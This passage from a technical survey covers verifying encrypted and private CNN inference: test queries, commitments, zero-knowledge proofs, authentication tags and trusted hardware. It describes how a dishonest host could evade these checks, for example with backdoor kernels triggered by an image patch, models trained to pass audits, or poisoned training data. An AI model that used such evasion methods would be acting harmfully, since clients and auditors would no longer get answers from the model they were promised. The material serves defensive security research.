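
*Fusion*, a protocol presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, relies on hidden queries throughout. The client doesn't need a copy of the model or help from a verification server. It needs only some public images whose correct labels it knows:

1. The client makes B copies of each of its R private images, adds T public images, and shuffles everything.
2. The client and the host run an ordinary semi-honest private prediction protocol on each image in turn, and only the client sees the results.
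3. The client checks that the model got enough of the public images right, and that all the copies of each private image got the same answer. If either check fails, it rejects the whole batch.

The client encrypts or secret-shares every copy with fresh random numbers, so the host can't tell which images are copies of each other.

Suppose a client sends two copies each of two private images, along with two public images. To give one wrong answer without being caught, the host has to change both copies of one private image and leave the other four images alone. There are 15 ways to choose two images out of six, and only two of them are matching pairs, so a host guessing at random succeeds 2 times in 15, or about 13%. To get both private images wrong, it has to pick all four copies, and the chance of that is 1 in 15.

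In general, the chance that a host cheats without detection is at most

```
R / C(RB + T, B)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula is for a host that changes the answer to one private image. The proof shows that changing more of them never improves its chances, provided there are at least as many public images as copies (T ≥ B). This condition matters because a host that wants to get every private image wrong only has to pick out the public ones. If there were just one of them among 2,561 images, it would succeed 1 time in 2,561.

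The protocol's designers aim for a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, which is about 9.1×10⁻¹³, or roughly one in a trillion.

A client with 512 images can achieve this with five copies of each plus five public images, a total of 2,565, or about five runs of the model per image. There are about 9.2×10¹⁴ ways to choose 5 of the 2,565, and 512 divided by this number is 5.6×10⁻¹³. With four copies, the client would need around 8,700 public images to reach the same bound, or 21 runs per image.

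A client with one image needs far more runs, 44 for a single answer. If it sends 22 copies of its image and 22 public images, there are about 2.10×10¹² ways to choose which runs are the copies, so the host's chance of guessing correctly is 4.8×10⁻¹³. With 43 runs, the client can only reduce that chance to 9.5×10⁻¹³, which just misses the target.

Five public images are enough for the formula but give almost no information about accuracy. An unmodified ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy gets all five right only about one time in four, and a worse model with 70% accuracy does so about one time in six. The designers therefore use at least 100 public images in their experiments. On six smaller datasets, the accuracy they measured with 100 images was within about two percentage points of the true value. They say they chose 100 because the results varied least at that number, even less than at 120. That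 difference is probably due to chance, since larger samples should give steadier results.

### What it costs

The designers tested ResNet-50 on images of ImageNet size with 100 public images. These are the costs for each private image:

| Private images in the batch | Copies of each | Runs per image | Data sent | Time, local network | Time, wide-area network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 39.9 GiB | 20.4 min | 34.2 min |
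| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 19.7 GiB | 10.1 min | 16.9 min |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.2 GiB | 6.8 min | 11.3 min |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 10.117 GiB | 5.2 min | 8.678 min |
| CrypTFlow2, no checks | 1 | 1 | 26.7 GiB | 4.0 min | 10.2 min |

CrypTFlow2 is one of the semi-honest protocols from the earlier section on single servers. On the wide-area network, *Fusion* with 512 images was 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2 and sent 2.64 times less data, although it ran the model five times as often. Most of this saving seems to come from Cheetah, a newer protocol that *Fusion* builds on. The checks make *Fusion* about five times slower than plain Cheetah.

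In the paper's measurements on the local network, *Fusion* took 5.2 minutes and CrypTFlow2 took 4.0, making *Fusion* 1.30 times slower. The paper's introduction, however, describes it as 1.30 times faster.

*Fusion* also compares its protocol with LevioSA, which uses cryptography to protect against malicious servers but does not check the model's accuracy. *Fusion*'s protocol was 48.06 times faster and sent 30.90 times less data. The test used 1,845 speech samples and a small network of fully connected layers with squaring as the activation, so the results may not apply well to CNNs. The protocol also assumes that the client does not deviate from it.

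The overhead per image is low only in large batches. At 8.678 minutes per image, a batch of 512 takes about 74 hours, and the client can't trust any of the answers until it has checked the batch. A hospital could wait that long for routine screening but not for an emergency scan. A single scan with 100 public images would need nine copies to reach the same bound, for a total of 109 runs, or about three hours on the wide-area network.

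### What the checks miss

The bound applies to a host that treats some images differently from others. If the host runs the same wrong model on every image, all copies get the same answer and the agreement check passes. In that case, only the public images can expose the host.

Suppose the host promised ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy but runs a smaller network with 70%. If the client tests 100 public images and requires at least 68 correct answers, an honest host fails about one time in 40, but the smaller network passes about 70% of the time. The client needs about 870 public images to keep both error rates near 2%. In a batch of 512, this raises the number of runs per image from 5.2 to 6.7, which seems well worth it.

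A host can also train a model that needs little computation on the public images, so that it does well on those and badly on everything else. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host doesn't need to know which images are tests if its model has memorised all of them. A hospital could avoid the problem by using its own old scans with confirmed diagnoses as tests.

Backdoors pass both checks. In the earlier example, the host adds a kernel that reacts only to one small patch and turns "fracture" into "no fracture". None of the public images contains the patch, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same. If a patient's scan contains it, so does every copy of the scan, and they all get the same wrong answer. Sensitive images wouldn't help either, because the owner can choose them to activate its own neurons but not a kernel that the host has added. The extra kernel gives zero on all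 of them, like the inactive neurons in *VerIDeep*.

Test queries can also fail to reveal the change when a server adds a little to every "no fracture" score, because all the copies change in the same way and accuracy on the public images falls only slightly.

An owner can test more strictly than a client, because it can compare the host's answers with those of its own copy. Any difference larger than the scheme's rounding errors suggests a change, even if both labels are wrong. An owner could also give clients images that are sensitive to changes in the model, along with the expected answers, to use in place of the public ones. Nobody seems to have tested such images with encrypted inference, but encryption would hide the information that the detectors of Hoque and colleagues rely on.

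The privacy proof for *Fusion* is weaker than its proof of correct answers. For a host that cheats, it reuses the simulator from the semi-honest protocol, on the grounds that the host sees only random shares. But the host may also find out that the client rejected a batch. It could tamper with one run so that the answer changes only for certain images, then learn something about the client's image from how the client reacts. The attacks on encryption keys in the previous section use the same kind of reaction.

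Neither check ensures that the host runs one particular model. The protocol treats a host that consistently uses a different model as honest if that model is accurate enough, so it can enforce a promised level of accuracy but not the use of a vendor's approved product. Test values hidden inside a ciphertext, as Sperling and Kulkarni propose, are also better at catching isolated tampering than a complete replacement. Showing that a specific model produced an answer requires a cryptographic proof from the host, which the next section covers.

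### Do commercial services swap models?

Almost all audits of companies that sell access to AI models concern language models. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a 2025 audit flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama, Meta's openly available language model, because the distribution of their answers differed from what the advertised model should give. These differences don't prove cheating, since a service may store the weights with less precision or add hidden instructions to each request. *AgentProv* reports that such instructions can cause text-based tests to flag honest providers. Its own test, which compares how models choose between software tools, distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in the evaluation.

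The evidence against resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, looks stronger. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements that found silent downgrades, switched models and billing errors at such services. It also cites a demonstration that someone can train a weaker model to pass the audits.

The main methods differ in what they compare:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each question to the service once and ranks the answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread out evenly. The researchers ran it on three major commercial services.
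- *KBF* (2026) asks factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, choosing ones that the real model answers consistently and, where possible, a cheaper model answers differently. It caught all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 services and raised no false alarms when it compared each service with itself. The 155 cases test the method and don't show that any service was cheating.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a provider that replaces only some of the answers. Honest settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces a few that are unusual for the real model under any setting. On 26 honest services, the rate of false alarms was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

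Much of this should be easier with CNNs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an auditor has to compare whole distributions of answers. An image classifier gives the same image the same label every time, apart from rounding errors under encryption, so a few wrong labels can be enough to reveal a change. The auditor picks the questions in *KBF*, much like sensitive images, because a different model would answer them differently.

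A host can also train a changed model to pass image tests. Wang and colleagues trained a compressed model on 1,000 of the older sensitive images for each class, and it passed more than 80% of new images made the same way. The model passed fewer than 2% of their own test images.

The audits don't show how often hosts of image models cheat, but a host that runs CNNs on encrypted data has much the same motive to cheat as a reseller.

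Replacing only some of the answers makes the change harder to detect by comparing single answers, but easier to detect with *Fusion*. Suppose a host uses a substitute CNN that needs less computation for 10% of its queries, and the substitute gives a different label on 7% of ordinary images. An owner who compares single answers sees a difference in only 0.7% of queries and needs about 430 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. In a *Fusion* batch of 512 images with five copies each, the two models would disagree on about 36 images. If the host picks the 10% at random, the copies of about 15 of those images would get conflicting answers, so the client would almost certainly reject the batch. The host is safer against *Fusion* if it uses the substitute for every query.

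## Can the host prove that it ran the agreed model?

Unlike test queries, a commitment can tie an answer to one particular model, provided the answer comes with evidence that the host computed it from the committed weights. The hash described earlier is a simple commitment, but it reveals the weights if they are easy to guess. If a model consisted of one whole-number weight from 0 to 63, anyone could hash all 64 numbers and see which result matches. The owner prevents this by hashing the weights together with a long, secret random number.

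Most schemes then follow the same steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The host runs the model on a client's image and produces evidence for that answer.
3. The client checks the evidence against the commitment and rejects the answer if they don't match.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes how a host can prove that it ran the agreed language model. The host proves each layer separately, so it can prove all the layers in parallel. It also publishes hashes of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so a verifier can check that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output.

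If the host owns the model, it could commit to a bad one. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client test the model on images with known labels after the host has committed to it. One round of tests would cover every later prediction, because the host would have to show each time that it was still using the same weights. The order matters because a host that already knows the test images can train a model to do well on them before it commits. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) also offers a proof that a committed CNN reaches a given accuracy on a public dataset. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), *zkCNN* gives no security definition for that proof, and the proof is open to this attack.

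### Tags on secret shares

In a two-server scheme, the servers can check each other with authentication tags. A tag is the secret value multiplied by a secret key. Neither server knows the key or the tag, because each holds only a share of both.

In the earlier example, the weight is 3, and server 1 cheats by using 11 instead of 10 as its share. Suppose the owner has drawn the key 13 and tagged the weight:

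| | Real value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 13 | 30 | 47 |
| Weight C | 3 | 10 | 57 |
| Tag of C, 13×3 | 39 | 25 | 14 |
| Mask B | 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Tag of B, 13×2 | 26 | 50 | 40 |
| V = C − B | 1 | 41 | 24 |
| Tag of V | 13 | 39 | 38 |

Each server gets its share of V's tag by subtracting its share of B's tag from its share of C's, just as it gets its share of V. When the servers reveal V to each other, each server multiplies V by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of V's tag. The two differences should add up to zero. If V is 1, server 1 gets 39 − 30 = 9 and server 2 gets 38 − 47 = −9.

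If server 1 uses 11, both servers see V = 2. Server 1 then gets 39 − 60 = −21 and server 2 gets 38 − 94 = −56. The total is −77, or 51 modulo 64, so server 2 knows something is wrong and stops before the client gets an answer. To pass the check, server 1 would have to add 13 to its number, but it doesn't know the key. It could work out what to send if it saw server 2's number first, so both servers commit to their numbers before revealing them.

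A guess would succeed one time in 64 here, but only about one time in 18 quintillion with a 64-bit key. Arithmetic modulo a power of two has another weakness: if server 1 changes its share by 32, any even key turns the change into a multiple of 64, which is zero modulo 64. Real protocols avoid this by working modulo a prime or by keeping extra bits.

The image and the triplets need tags too, which adds work to the preparation. Tags also don't reveal a wrongly garbled ReLU circuit. One standard remedy is cut-and-choose, in which the garbler prepares many circuits, the evaluator opens and checks a random selection, and the two parties use the rest.

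This evidence convinces the honest server, not the client. If both servers are dishonest, they can add 30 and 47 to recover the key and then forge any tag.

### Checking the stored model

*Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses three servers. The model's owner computes authenticators, which are similar to tags, for the shares of the model before uploading them. The owner or a client can later use the authenticators to check that the servers still hold the same shares. The servers blind their replies with random numbers so that the client doesn't learn the weights.

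Their predictions use replicated secret sharing, which needs no triplets. The weight 3 becomes the three shares 10, 20 and 37, and the pixel 7 becomes 50, 6 and 15. Each server holds two of the three shares of each number:

| Server | Weight shares | Pixel shares | Products it adds up | Modulo 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20 | 50, 6 | 10×50 + 10×6 + 20×50 | 24 |
| 2 | 20, 37 | 6, 15 | 20×6 + 20×15 + 37×6 | 2 |
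| 3 | 37, 10 | 15, 50 | 37×15 + 37×50 + 10×15 | 59 |

The three results add up to 85, which wraps round to 21, or 7×3. Each server masks its result and sends it to one neighbour, so that each server again holds two shares. Cao and colleagues report that a private prediction takes 0.098 seconds and uses 6.80 MB of communication.

The check covers the weights in storage, which helps if a disk fails or someone corrupts a file, but it doesn't seem to cover how a server uses them afterwards. If server 1 stores the right share but calculates with 11 instead of 10, its result becomes 16 instead of 24 and the total becomes 13. Server 3 also holds the 10, but it computes different products and doesn't detect the error.

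Cao and colleagues say that the only earlier scheme with both private prediction and a check on the model was SecureDL, from *Secure and Verifiable Inference in Deep Neural Networks*. It replaces the activation functions with low-degree polynomials and relies on homomorphic encryption, which makes it slower. They also say that earlier proofs of correct results may miss small changes to the weights. That is a fair criticism of tests that mix known images into the input, but it doesn't apply to a proof tied to a commitment, because a model with even one changed weight no longer matches the commitment.

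### Turning a convolution into equations

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host convince a client that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing the weights. The host has to write the network as equations that the client can check. With one equation per multiplication, the first layer of the small MNIST network described earlier would need 230,400 equations.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with a version of the sumcheck protocol designed for two-dimensional convolutions. Sumcheck lets a client verify a long sum while doing very little of the arithmetic itself. The simplest case is one position of kernel A on the toy image, where the host claims that the sum is 3:

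```
patch      kernel A
3 1         1 -1
2 1         0  1

patch(r, c)  = 3 - r - 2c + rc
kernel(r, c) = 1 - r - 2c + 3rc
```

Here r is 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom row, and c is 0 for the left column and 1 for the right. The two formulas reproduce the eight numbers above. They can also be evaluated at other points, such as r = 5, which have no meaning in the image but help to detect cheating.

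1. The host multiplies the two formulas, adds up the left and right columns, and leaves r open. It sends the resulting polynomial, r² − 2r + 2. The client puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 1, and checks that they add up to 3.
2. The client picks a random r, say 5, for which the polynomial gives 17. The host now sets r to 5 and leaves c open, which gives 39c² − 38c + 8. The client checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
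3. The client picks a random c, say 2, for which the second polynomial gives 88. This should equal patch(5, 2) × kernel(5, 2). The client computes the first factor, 4, from its own image. The host supplies the second, 22, with a short proof that the committed weights give this number. Since 4×22 = 88, the client accepts.

If the host claims that the sum is 4, it needs a different first polynomial, such as r² − r + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 4. At r = 5 this gives 22 instead of 17, so the host has to defend another false number in the next round, and the final product won't match. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. In real proofs, r comes from an enormous range, so the host has almost no chance of hitting one of those points.

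Each doubling of the number of products adds only one round, so 230,400 products take 18 rounds. The number 22 is a mixture of the kernel's weights and would reveal something about them, so in the zero-knowledge version the host also masks what it sends. The host can produce the whole proof alone by hashing its own earlier messages to get the random numbers.

ReLU needs different equations. To prove that ReLU leaves 21 unchanged, the host commits to its six binary digits, 010101. The client checks that each digit is 0 or 1, that together they represent 21, and that the first digit is 0, which means the number is positive. For −2, which is 62 modulo 64, the digits are 111110. The first digit is 1, so the number is negative and the output must be 0. With 32-bit numbers, each ReLU takes more than thirty equations.

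*pvCNN* (2022) expresses convolutions as equations between whole matrices and other operations as ordinary equations, then uses commitments to link the layers' proofs.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* notes that zkCNN's proofs also have knowledge soundness if they use a suitable commitment scheme, so anyone who can produce a valid proof must have a set of weights that fits it.

### What the proofs cost

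Early proofs were far too slow for real networks. *vCNN* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2020) made proving 20 times faster for a simple MNIST network and 18,000 times faster for VGG16. The best current proving time for VGG16 is 12.6 seconds, from *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). That is 6.7 times faster than the older system zkCNN. It is ten times as long as running the network on a CPU without a proof, while general-purpose proof systems typically take over a thousand times as long.

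The improvement comes from convolutions with many channels. In Qu and colleagues' method, the work of proving a layer grows with the number of its input and output values rather than the number of multiplications. The MNIST layer above has about 10,000 such values and 230,400 multiplications.

*Bionetta* (2025) compares its own system with ezkl, a widely used general tool:

| Network | Bionetta, proving | Bionetta, checking | ezkl, proving | ezkl, checking | ezkl, memory |
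|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 3.75 s | 0.010 s | 535 s | 2.0 s | 5 GB |
| VGG11-mini | 7.70 s | 0.020 s | 2,650 s | 9.7 s | 42 GB |
| ResNet18 | 14.10 s | 0.015 s | 6,840 s | 25.3 s | 104 GB |
| MobileNetV2 | 24.50 s | 0.018 s | 14,320 s | 40.6 s | 204 GB |

Bionetta's proofs are 0.88 KB for every network. But Bionetta is mainly meant for proofs that clients make on their own devices, and its server-side times are estimates based on the number of equations. These times are therefore weaker evidence about a cloud host than Qu and colleagues' measurement.

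The time also depends heavily on the network and the settings. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), the same ezkl tool took 15 seconds to prove one answer from a small CNN that detects deepfakes. The proof was 23 KB and took 7 seconds to check. The host has to make a new proof for every image. Only the setup happens once, although the paper describes the proving time as a one-time requirement.

For larger networks, *ZKTorch* (2025) proves ResNet-50 inference while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the ordinary network's. Its compiler cut proving time by a factor of 4.8 and proof size by a factor of 2,398.

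A host can produce evidence much faster if the client accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares two methods on a language model with seven billion weights. A full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check. In the lighter method, the host commits to all the values the model computed and then opens only those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds. The lighter method's evidence is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 KB, and its security depends on an assumption about how different models' values differ from each other. The opened path also includes weights, so each answer reveals a little of the model, which is a problem for an owner that wants to keep it secret.

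In zkCNN and VerfCNN, the proof hides the model from the client but doesn't hide the image from the host. A hospital could be sure that the host had run the right model on its scan, but the host could also see the scan.

### Proofs about encrypted images

To protect the image as well, the host can compute on ciphertexts and prove that it did so correctly. Viand and colleagues call this verifiable FHE. In the toy scheme, the host multiplies the first half of the ciphertext, 26, by the weight 3 and gets 78, which wraps round to 14. The proof has to cover the wrapping, so the host shows that 78 = 1×64 + 14 and that 14 is between 0 and 63. The second part takes more computation because the host has to break 14 into binary digits, as for ReLU.

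This wrapping is awkward because the ciphertext and the proof system wrap around at different numbers. Viand and colleagues save work by postponing the wrapping. A typical proof system can hold 254-bit numbers, so the host can multiply several 60-bit numbers before it has to wrap the result. This cuts the work of wrapping to about a quarter, or to an eighth if the host splits the 60-bit modulus into two 30-bit ones.

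Private weights cause further problems:

- A proof that the host multiplied the pixel by *some* weight is worthless. In arithmetic modulo 64, multiplying 7 by a suitable weight can give any result from 0 to 63, so every answer has a valid proof. The host also has to prove that the weight matches a commitment.
- The proof must also show that the weights are within a safe range, because oversized ones allow the key attack described earlier.
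- The noise in the result can reveal something about the weights. The host hides this by adding extra noise, and has to prove that it added it properly.
- Homomorphic authentication tags, a cheaper alternative to proofs, don't work. Only the client can create valid tags, so the host has none for its own weights.

Viand and colleagues measured two small computations that meet these requirements. They used the BGV encryption scheme, ciphertexts with 8,192 coefficients, and a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. Groth16 is a general proof system, while Rinocchio is designed for arithmetic like that of FHE:

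| Computation on an encrypted input | Without proof | Groth16, proving | Groth16, checking | Rinocchio, proving | Rinocchio, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by private numbers and add others | 0.011 s | 473 s | 0.002 s | 305 s | 0.153 s |
| Subtract private numbers, square, and shrink the modulus | 0.014 s | 634 s | 0.002 s | 443 s | 0.181 s |

Groth16 also needs a setup of 8 to 11 minutes, which the two sides can reuse for many queries. Two other systems need no setup but took more than an hour per proof.

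The client's part is quick, but the host needs roughly 30,000 times as long as it would without a proof. A CNN is far larger than these examples, but if the same ratio held, the encrypted LeNet prediction that took 2.9 seconds in an earlier section would need about a day, and the 301-second ResNet-20 prediction more than three months. These are only rough guesses, because real encrypted CNNs use CKKS, whose rounding steps are harder to prove than BGV's, while proof systems have improved since 2023.

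*VHENN* combines homomorphic encryption with a proof system for the same kind of arithmetic. It uses packing, so one equation covers many encrypted numbers, and needs 10 to 1,000 times fewer equations. It reports setup, proving and checking times more than 10,000 times shorter than those of other private prediction schemes. That improvement would make encrypted LeNet feasible, but its size depends on which schemes *VHENN* is compared with. Lu et al. (2025) propose a faster verifiable scheme for convolutional layers only, so the other layers need their own protection.

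### A cheaper check with a hidden row

*vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called a blind hash instead of proofs. The client adds a secret combination of its data to the data before encrypting it.

Suppose the client has two tiny images with two pixels each, (3, 1) and (2, 4). It picks two secret numbers, 5 and 9, and computes a third row:

```
5×(3, 1) + 9×(2, 4) = (33, 41)
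```

The client encrypts all three rows and sends them to the host, which multiplies each by the weights 2 and 3. The decrypted results are 9, 16 and 189. The client checks that 5×9 + 9×16 = 189. If the host had changed the first result to 10, the left side would be 194. The host can't adjust the third result to match, because it doesn't know the 5 and the 9.

The check adds little computing time. In a test with matrix multiplication, the host's time rose from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds and the client's from 57.3 to 58.5. But the check doesn't show which weights the host used. If the host uses 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3 for every row, the results are 10, 20 and 230, and 5×10 + 9×20 = 230. Because all the rows change together, the client accepts the wrong model. Lou and colleagues also describe hashing the weights, which works when the client owns the model.

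They write that the method works for any arithmetic function, but the check holds only for linear ones. If the host squares the first pixel of each row, it gets 9, 4 and 1,089, but the third value would have to be 5×9 + 9×4 = 81 to pass the check. In a CNN, the client would have to decrypt and check the results of every linear layer before the next activation. The client would then see many intermediate values and could work out the weights from them.

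### Hiding the image and the model together

Few systems protect the image and the model from the host and also prove the result:

| Approach | Image hidden from host | Model hidden from host | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Qu and colleagues | No | No | Every step |
| Two servers with tagged shares | Yes | Yes | Every step, unless both servers cheat |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The stored weights |
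| Viand and colleagues | Yes | No | Every step, but so far only small computations |
| Lou and colleagues | Yes | Only if the client owns it | Linear steps, but not which weights |

*Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud* (Wu, Homsi and Zhang, 2024) combines multi-server computation with zero-knowledge proofs. For LeNet, a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, this takes less than 300 seconds across three servers. This is much slower than using tags, but the client can check a proof itself, whereas tags require it to trust that at least one server is honest.

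Encrypting the model under FHE has an advantage here because the host then has no private inputs. It works only on ciphertexts that other parties gave it, and the owner can publish a hash of the encrypted weights. Viand and colleagues' simplest test, a single multiplication of two ciphertexts from the client, took 0.32 seconds to prove with Rinocchio, far less time than the computations with private inputs. That test left out the step that shrinks the product back to normal size, which Rinocchio can't easily prove. Nobody seems to have proved a whole CNN this way.

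### Spot checks after the fact

A client that doesn't need certainty about every answer can audit some of them later. Jin and colleagues divide a network into blocks of consecutive layers. For each prediction, the host stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes. The client then picks a block for a trusted execution environment (TEE) to check. The TEE, a protected area of a processor on the host's side, is covered in the next section. It checks the block's weights against their hashes, repeats the block's calculation, and reports only whether the result matches, so the weights stay secret.

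The client has to keep its choice of block secret until the host has sent the hashes. Otherwise the host could compute that block honestly and cheat on the rest. The host produces the hashes itself, but each block's input has to match the previous block's output, and the chain starts from the client's own input and the published hash of the model.

Two of the four test models were vision models, though both were transformers rather than CNNs. With blocks of four layers, storing and hashing the numbers raised the time per image for the smaller one, ViT-Large, from 212 to 241 milliseconds. The evidence was about 1 MB, and checking one block took 5.4 seconds. This is far less than any of the proofs above require, because the host does the heavy computation only for the blocks a client chooses.

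The more of the computation the host changes, the more likely the client is to catch it. A ResNet-50 with four layers per block has 13 blocks. If the host runs a completely different network, every block is wrong, so checking any one of them exposes it. If the host tampers with one block, checking a random block has a 1 in 13 chance of finding it. A client that checks one random block in each of 38 such predictions has a 95% chance of catching the host. Jin and colleagues' calculations for fine-tuning a language model show the same pattern. If the host skips half the training steps, a client that checks 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of detecting it. If the host changes 10% of the weights at one step, the client has to check half the blocks for a 50% chance.

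A backdoor in an extra kernel is harder to catch. On ordinary images, the kernel outputs zero, and the values passed between blocks can be exactly those of the agreed model. The host can then give the TEE the original weights and pass every check. A check can fail only when an image contains the trigger, so the client would have to audit that particular prediction.

The TEE also has to allow for rounding differences between processors, so the host may be able to disguise some tampering as rounding error. With 16-bit numbers, Jin and colleagues found that changes small enough to look like rounding errors could alter the model's answer. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack was easy to tell apart from them. They therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking predictions.

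Jin and colleagues' host works on unencrypted data, but their method could probably also work on ciphertexts. A repeated block would have to give exactly the same ciphertext, so the host couldn't hide changes among rounding errors. However, repeating a block of an encrypted CNN inside a TEE would take far longer than 5 seconds.

### Models that were bad before the commitment

This evidence shows only that the host used the committed weights. If someone adds the trigger kernel from the earlier example to a vendor's fracture detector before the vendor commits to it, the host can still prove every step that turns a scan with the patch into "no fracture", because the committed model computes that result. The same holds if the committed model was hijacked to also read digits or recognise faces.

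Accuracy tests would probably miss both changes, so the owner would need evidence that also covers training. Jin and colleagues' method provides this for fine-tuning. The client hashes its training data in advance, and the host's records have to match the agreed data, settings and starting model. If the host adds poisoned images afterwards, the affected blocks won't match. For ViT-Large, the records added 26% to 71% to the training time, depending on block size, while training entirely inside a TEE took about 30 times as long.

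This would stop a host from hijacking the model while training it, as in the attack by He and colleagues. It wouldn't stop an attacker who poisoned the data before the client hashed it, as in the original hijacking attack. The client's hash would then also cover the disguised images of digits, and an honest host would train on them as agreed.

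## How far can trusted hardware vouch for the host?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can check a few layers after the fact, or it can run the whole network on an unencrypted image. The rest of the server, including the host's operating system, cannot read or change what happens inside the TEE. The processor also signs an attestation report that identifies the program it has loaded there.

Suppose an AI vendor's fracture detector runs in a TEE on a rented server, and a hospital wants to use it:

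1. The host loads the vendor's program into the TEE, and the processor computes a hash of it, known as the measurement. The program contains a hash of the vendor's weights and refuses to run with any others.
2. The vendor checks an attestation report, then sends the TEE the key to its encrypted weights.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The program makes a new pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report with the measurement, the random number and the public key.
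4. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one the vendor published. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.
5. The hospital encrypts its scan with the public key. The program decrypts the scan inside the TEE, runs the network and returns an encrypted answer.

Checking the program's measurement gives the hospital both privacy and integrity. A different program would have a different measurement, and the vendor's program won't accept different weights. The program computes ReLU exactly, and nobody has to prepare multiplication triplets or prove that the computation was correct.

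Trusted hardware is also fast compared with cryptography. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) estimated that running a network in a TEE was at least 200 times faster than using SafetyNets, an early proof system, and at least 1,000 times faster than using Gazelle.

### Whom the client has to trust

The hospital now has to trust the chip maker instead of the host. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system for protecting whole virtual machines, the client has to trust that AMD put no backdoors in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and issues authentic certificates, and that the firmware of the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws. The client doesn't have to trust the cloud's network, storage or other software.

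Trusting the chip maker is in one respect easier than assuming non-collusion, since a chip maker has little reason to want a particular hospital's scans. But a single flaw in the chip affects every client who relies on it.

Like a cryptographic proof, attestation doesn't show whether the vendor's model is any good. It doesn't show whether the code is safe either, so the report will still be valid if the program writes scans to a log. The hospital needs someone to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published measurement.

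Another weak point is the connection between the client and the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker redirects a client to a compromised machine even though the client has checked a genuine one. Putting a public key in the report, as in step 3, is meant to tie the report to the connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying them together, and none prevented the redirection. The protocol checks which software is running but not which server it runs on. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

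### Handing the multiplications to a GPU

Early TEEs ran only on ordinary processors and had little memory. The Intel SGX chips that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 MB of protected memory, but VGG16's weights take up about 550 MB. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster.

Slalom leaves the linear layers to an unprotected GPU and computes the activations inside the trusted execution environment. ReLU, the bottleneck in the earlier schemes, takes little computation on unencrypted numbers. In VGG16, the nonlinear operations account for about 1.5% of the computation on one CPU thread.

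The host controls the GPU and could make it return wrong results, so the TEE checks each layer with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The last layer of the toy network shows how it works:

```
pooled values     weights      scores
3  1               2  -1       5  1
                  -1   4
```

The TEE picks a secret random number for each score, say 4 and 7. Before any image arrives, it combines each row of weights with them, which gives 2×4 − 1×7 = 1 and −1×4 + 4×7 = 24. When the GPU returns the scores 5 and 1, the TEE does two short calculations:

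```
from the scores:          5×4 + 1×7  = 27
from the pooled values:   3×1 + 1×24 = 27
```

If the GPU uses a weight of 5 instead of 4, the scores become 5 and 2, and the first line gives 34. The blind hash in the previous section would not have detected this.

The GPU could also return −2 and 5, which changes the answer to "no fracture" and still passes the check, since −2×4 + 5×7 = 27. But to find such a pair, the host would need the 4 and the 7, which never leave the TEE. Tramèr and Boneh draw these numbers from a range of about a million and check every layer twice. For a network with 50 layers, the host has less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong answer accepted.

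Checking the toy layer takes as many multiplications as computing it. In general, though, a check needs one multiplication for each input and output value, however many products the layer contains. For the first layer of the small MNIST network, two checks take about 20,000 multiplications, compared with 230,400 for computing the layer. The TEE also only has to store the combined weights, which take up 36 MB for VGG16.

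To hide the image from the GPU, the TEE adds random masks to each layer's input, much as the client does in Delphi. The TEE computes the layer's output for the masks alone in advance, then subtracts it from the GPU's result.

The TEE needs fresh masks for every image, and this preparation takes as much computation as the layer itself. It therefore has to prepare during quiet periods, and the speed-ups for hidden images leave that work out:

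| Network | Speed-up over running entirely in the TEE, results checked | Results checked and image hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet with some activations removed | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |

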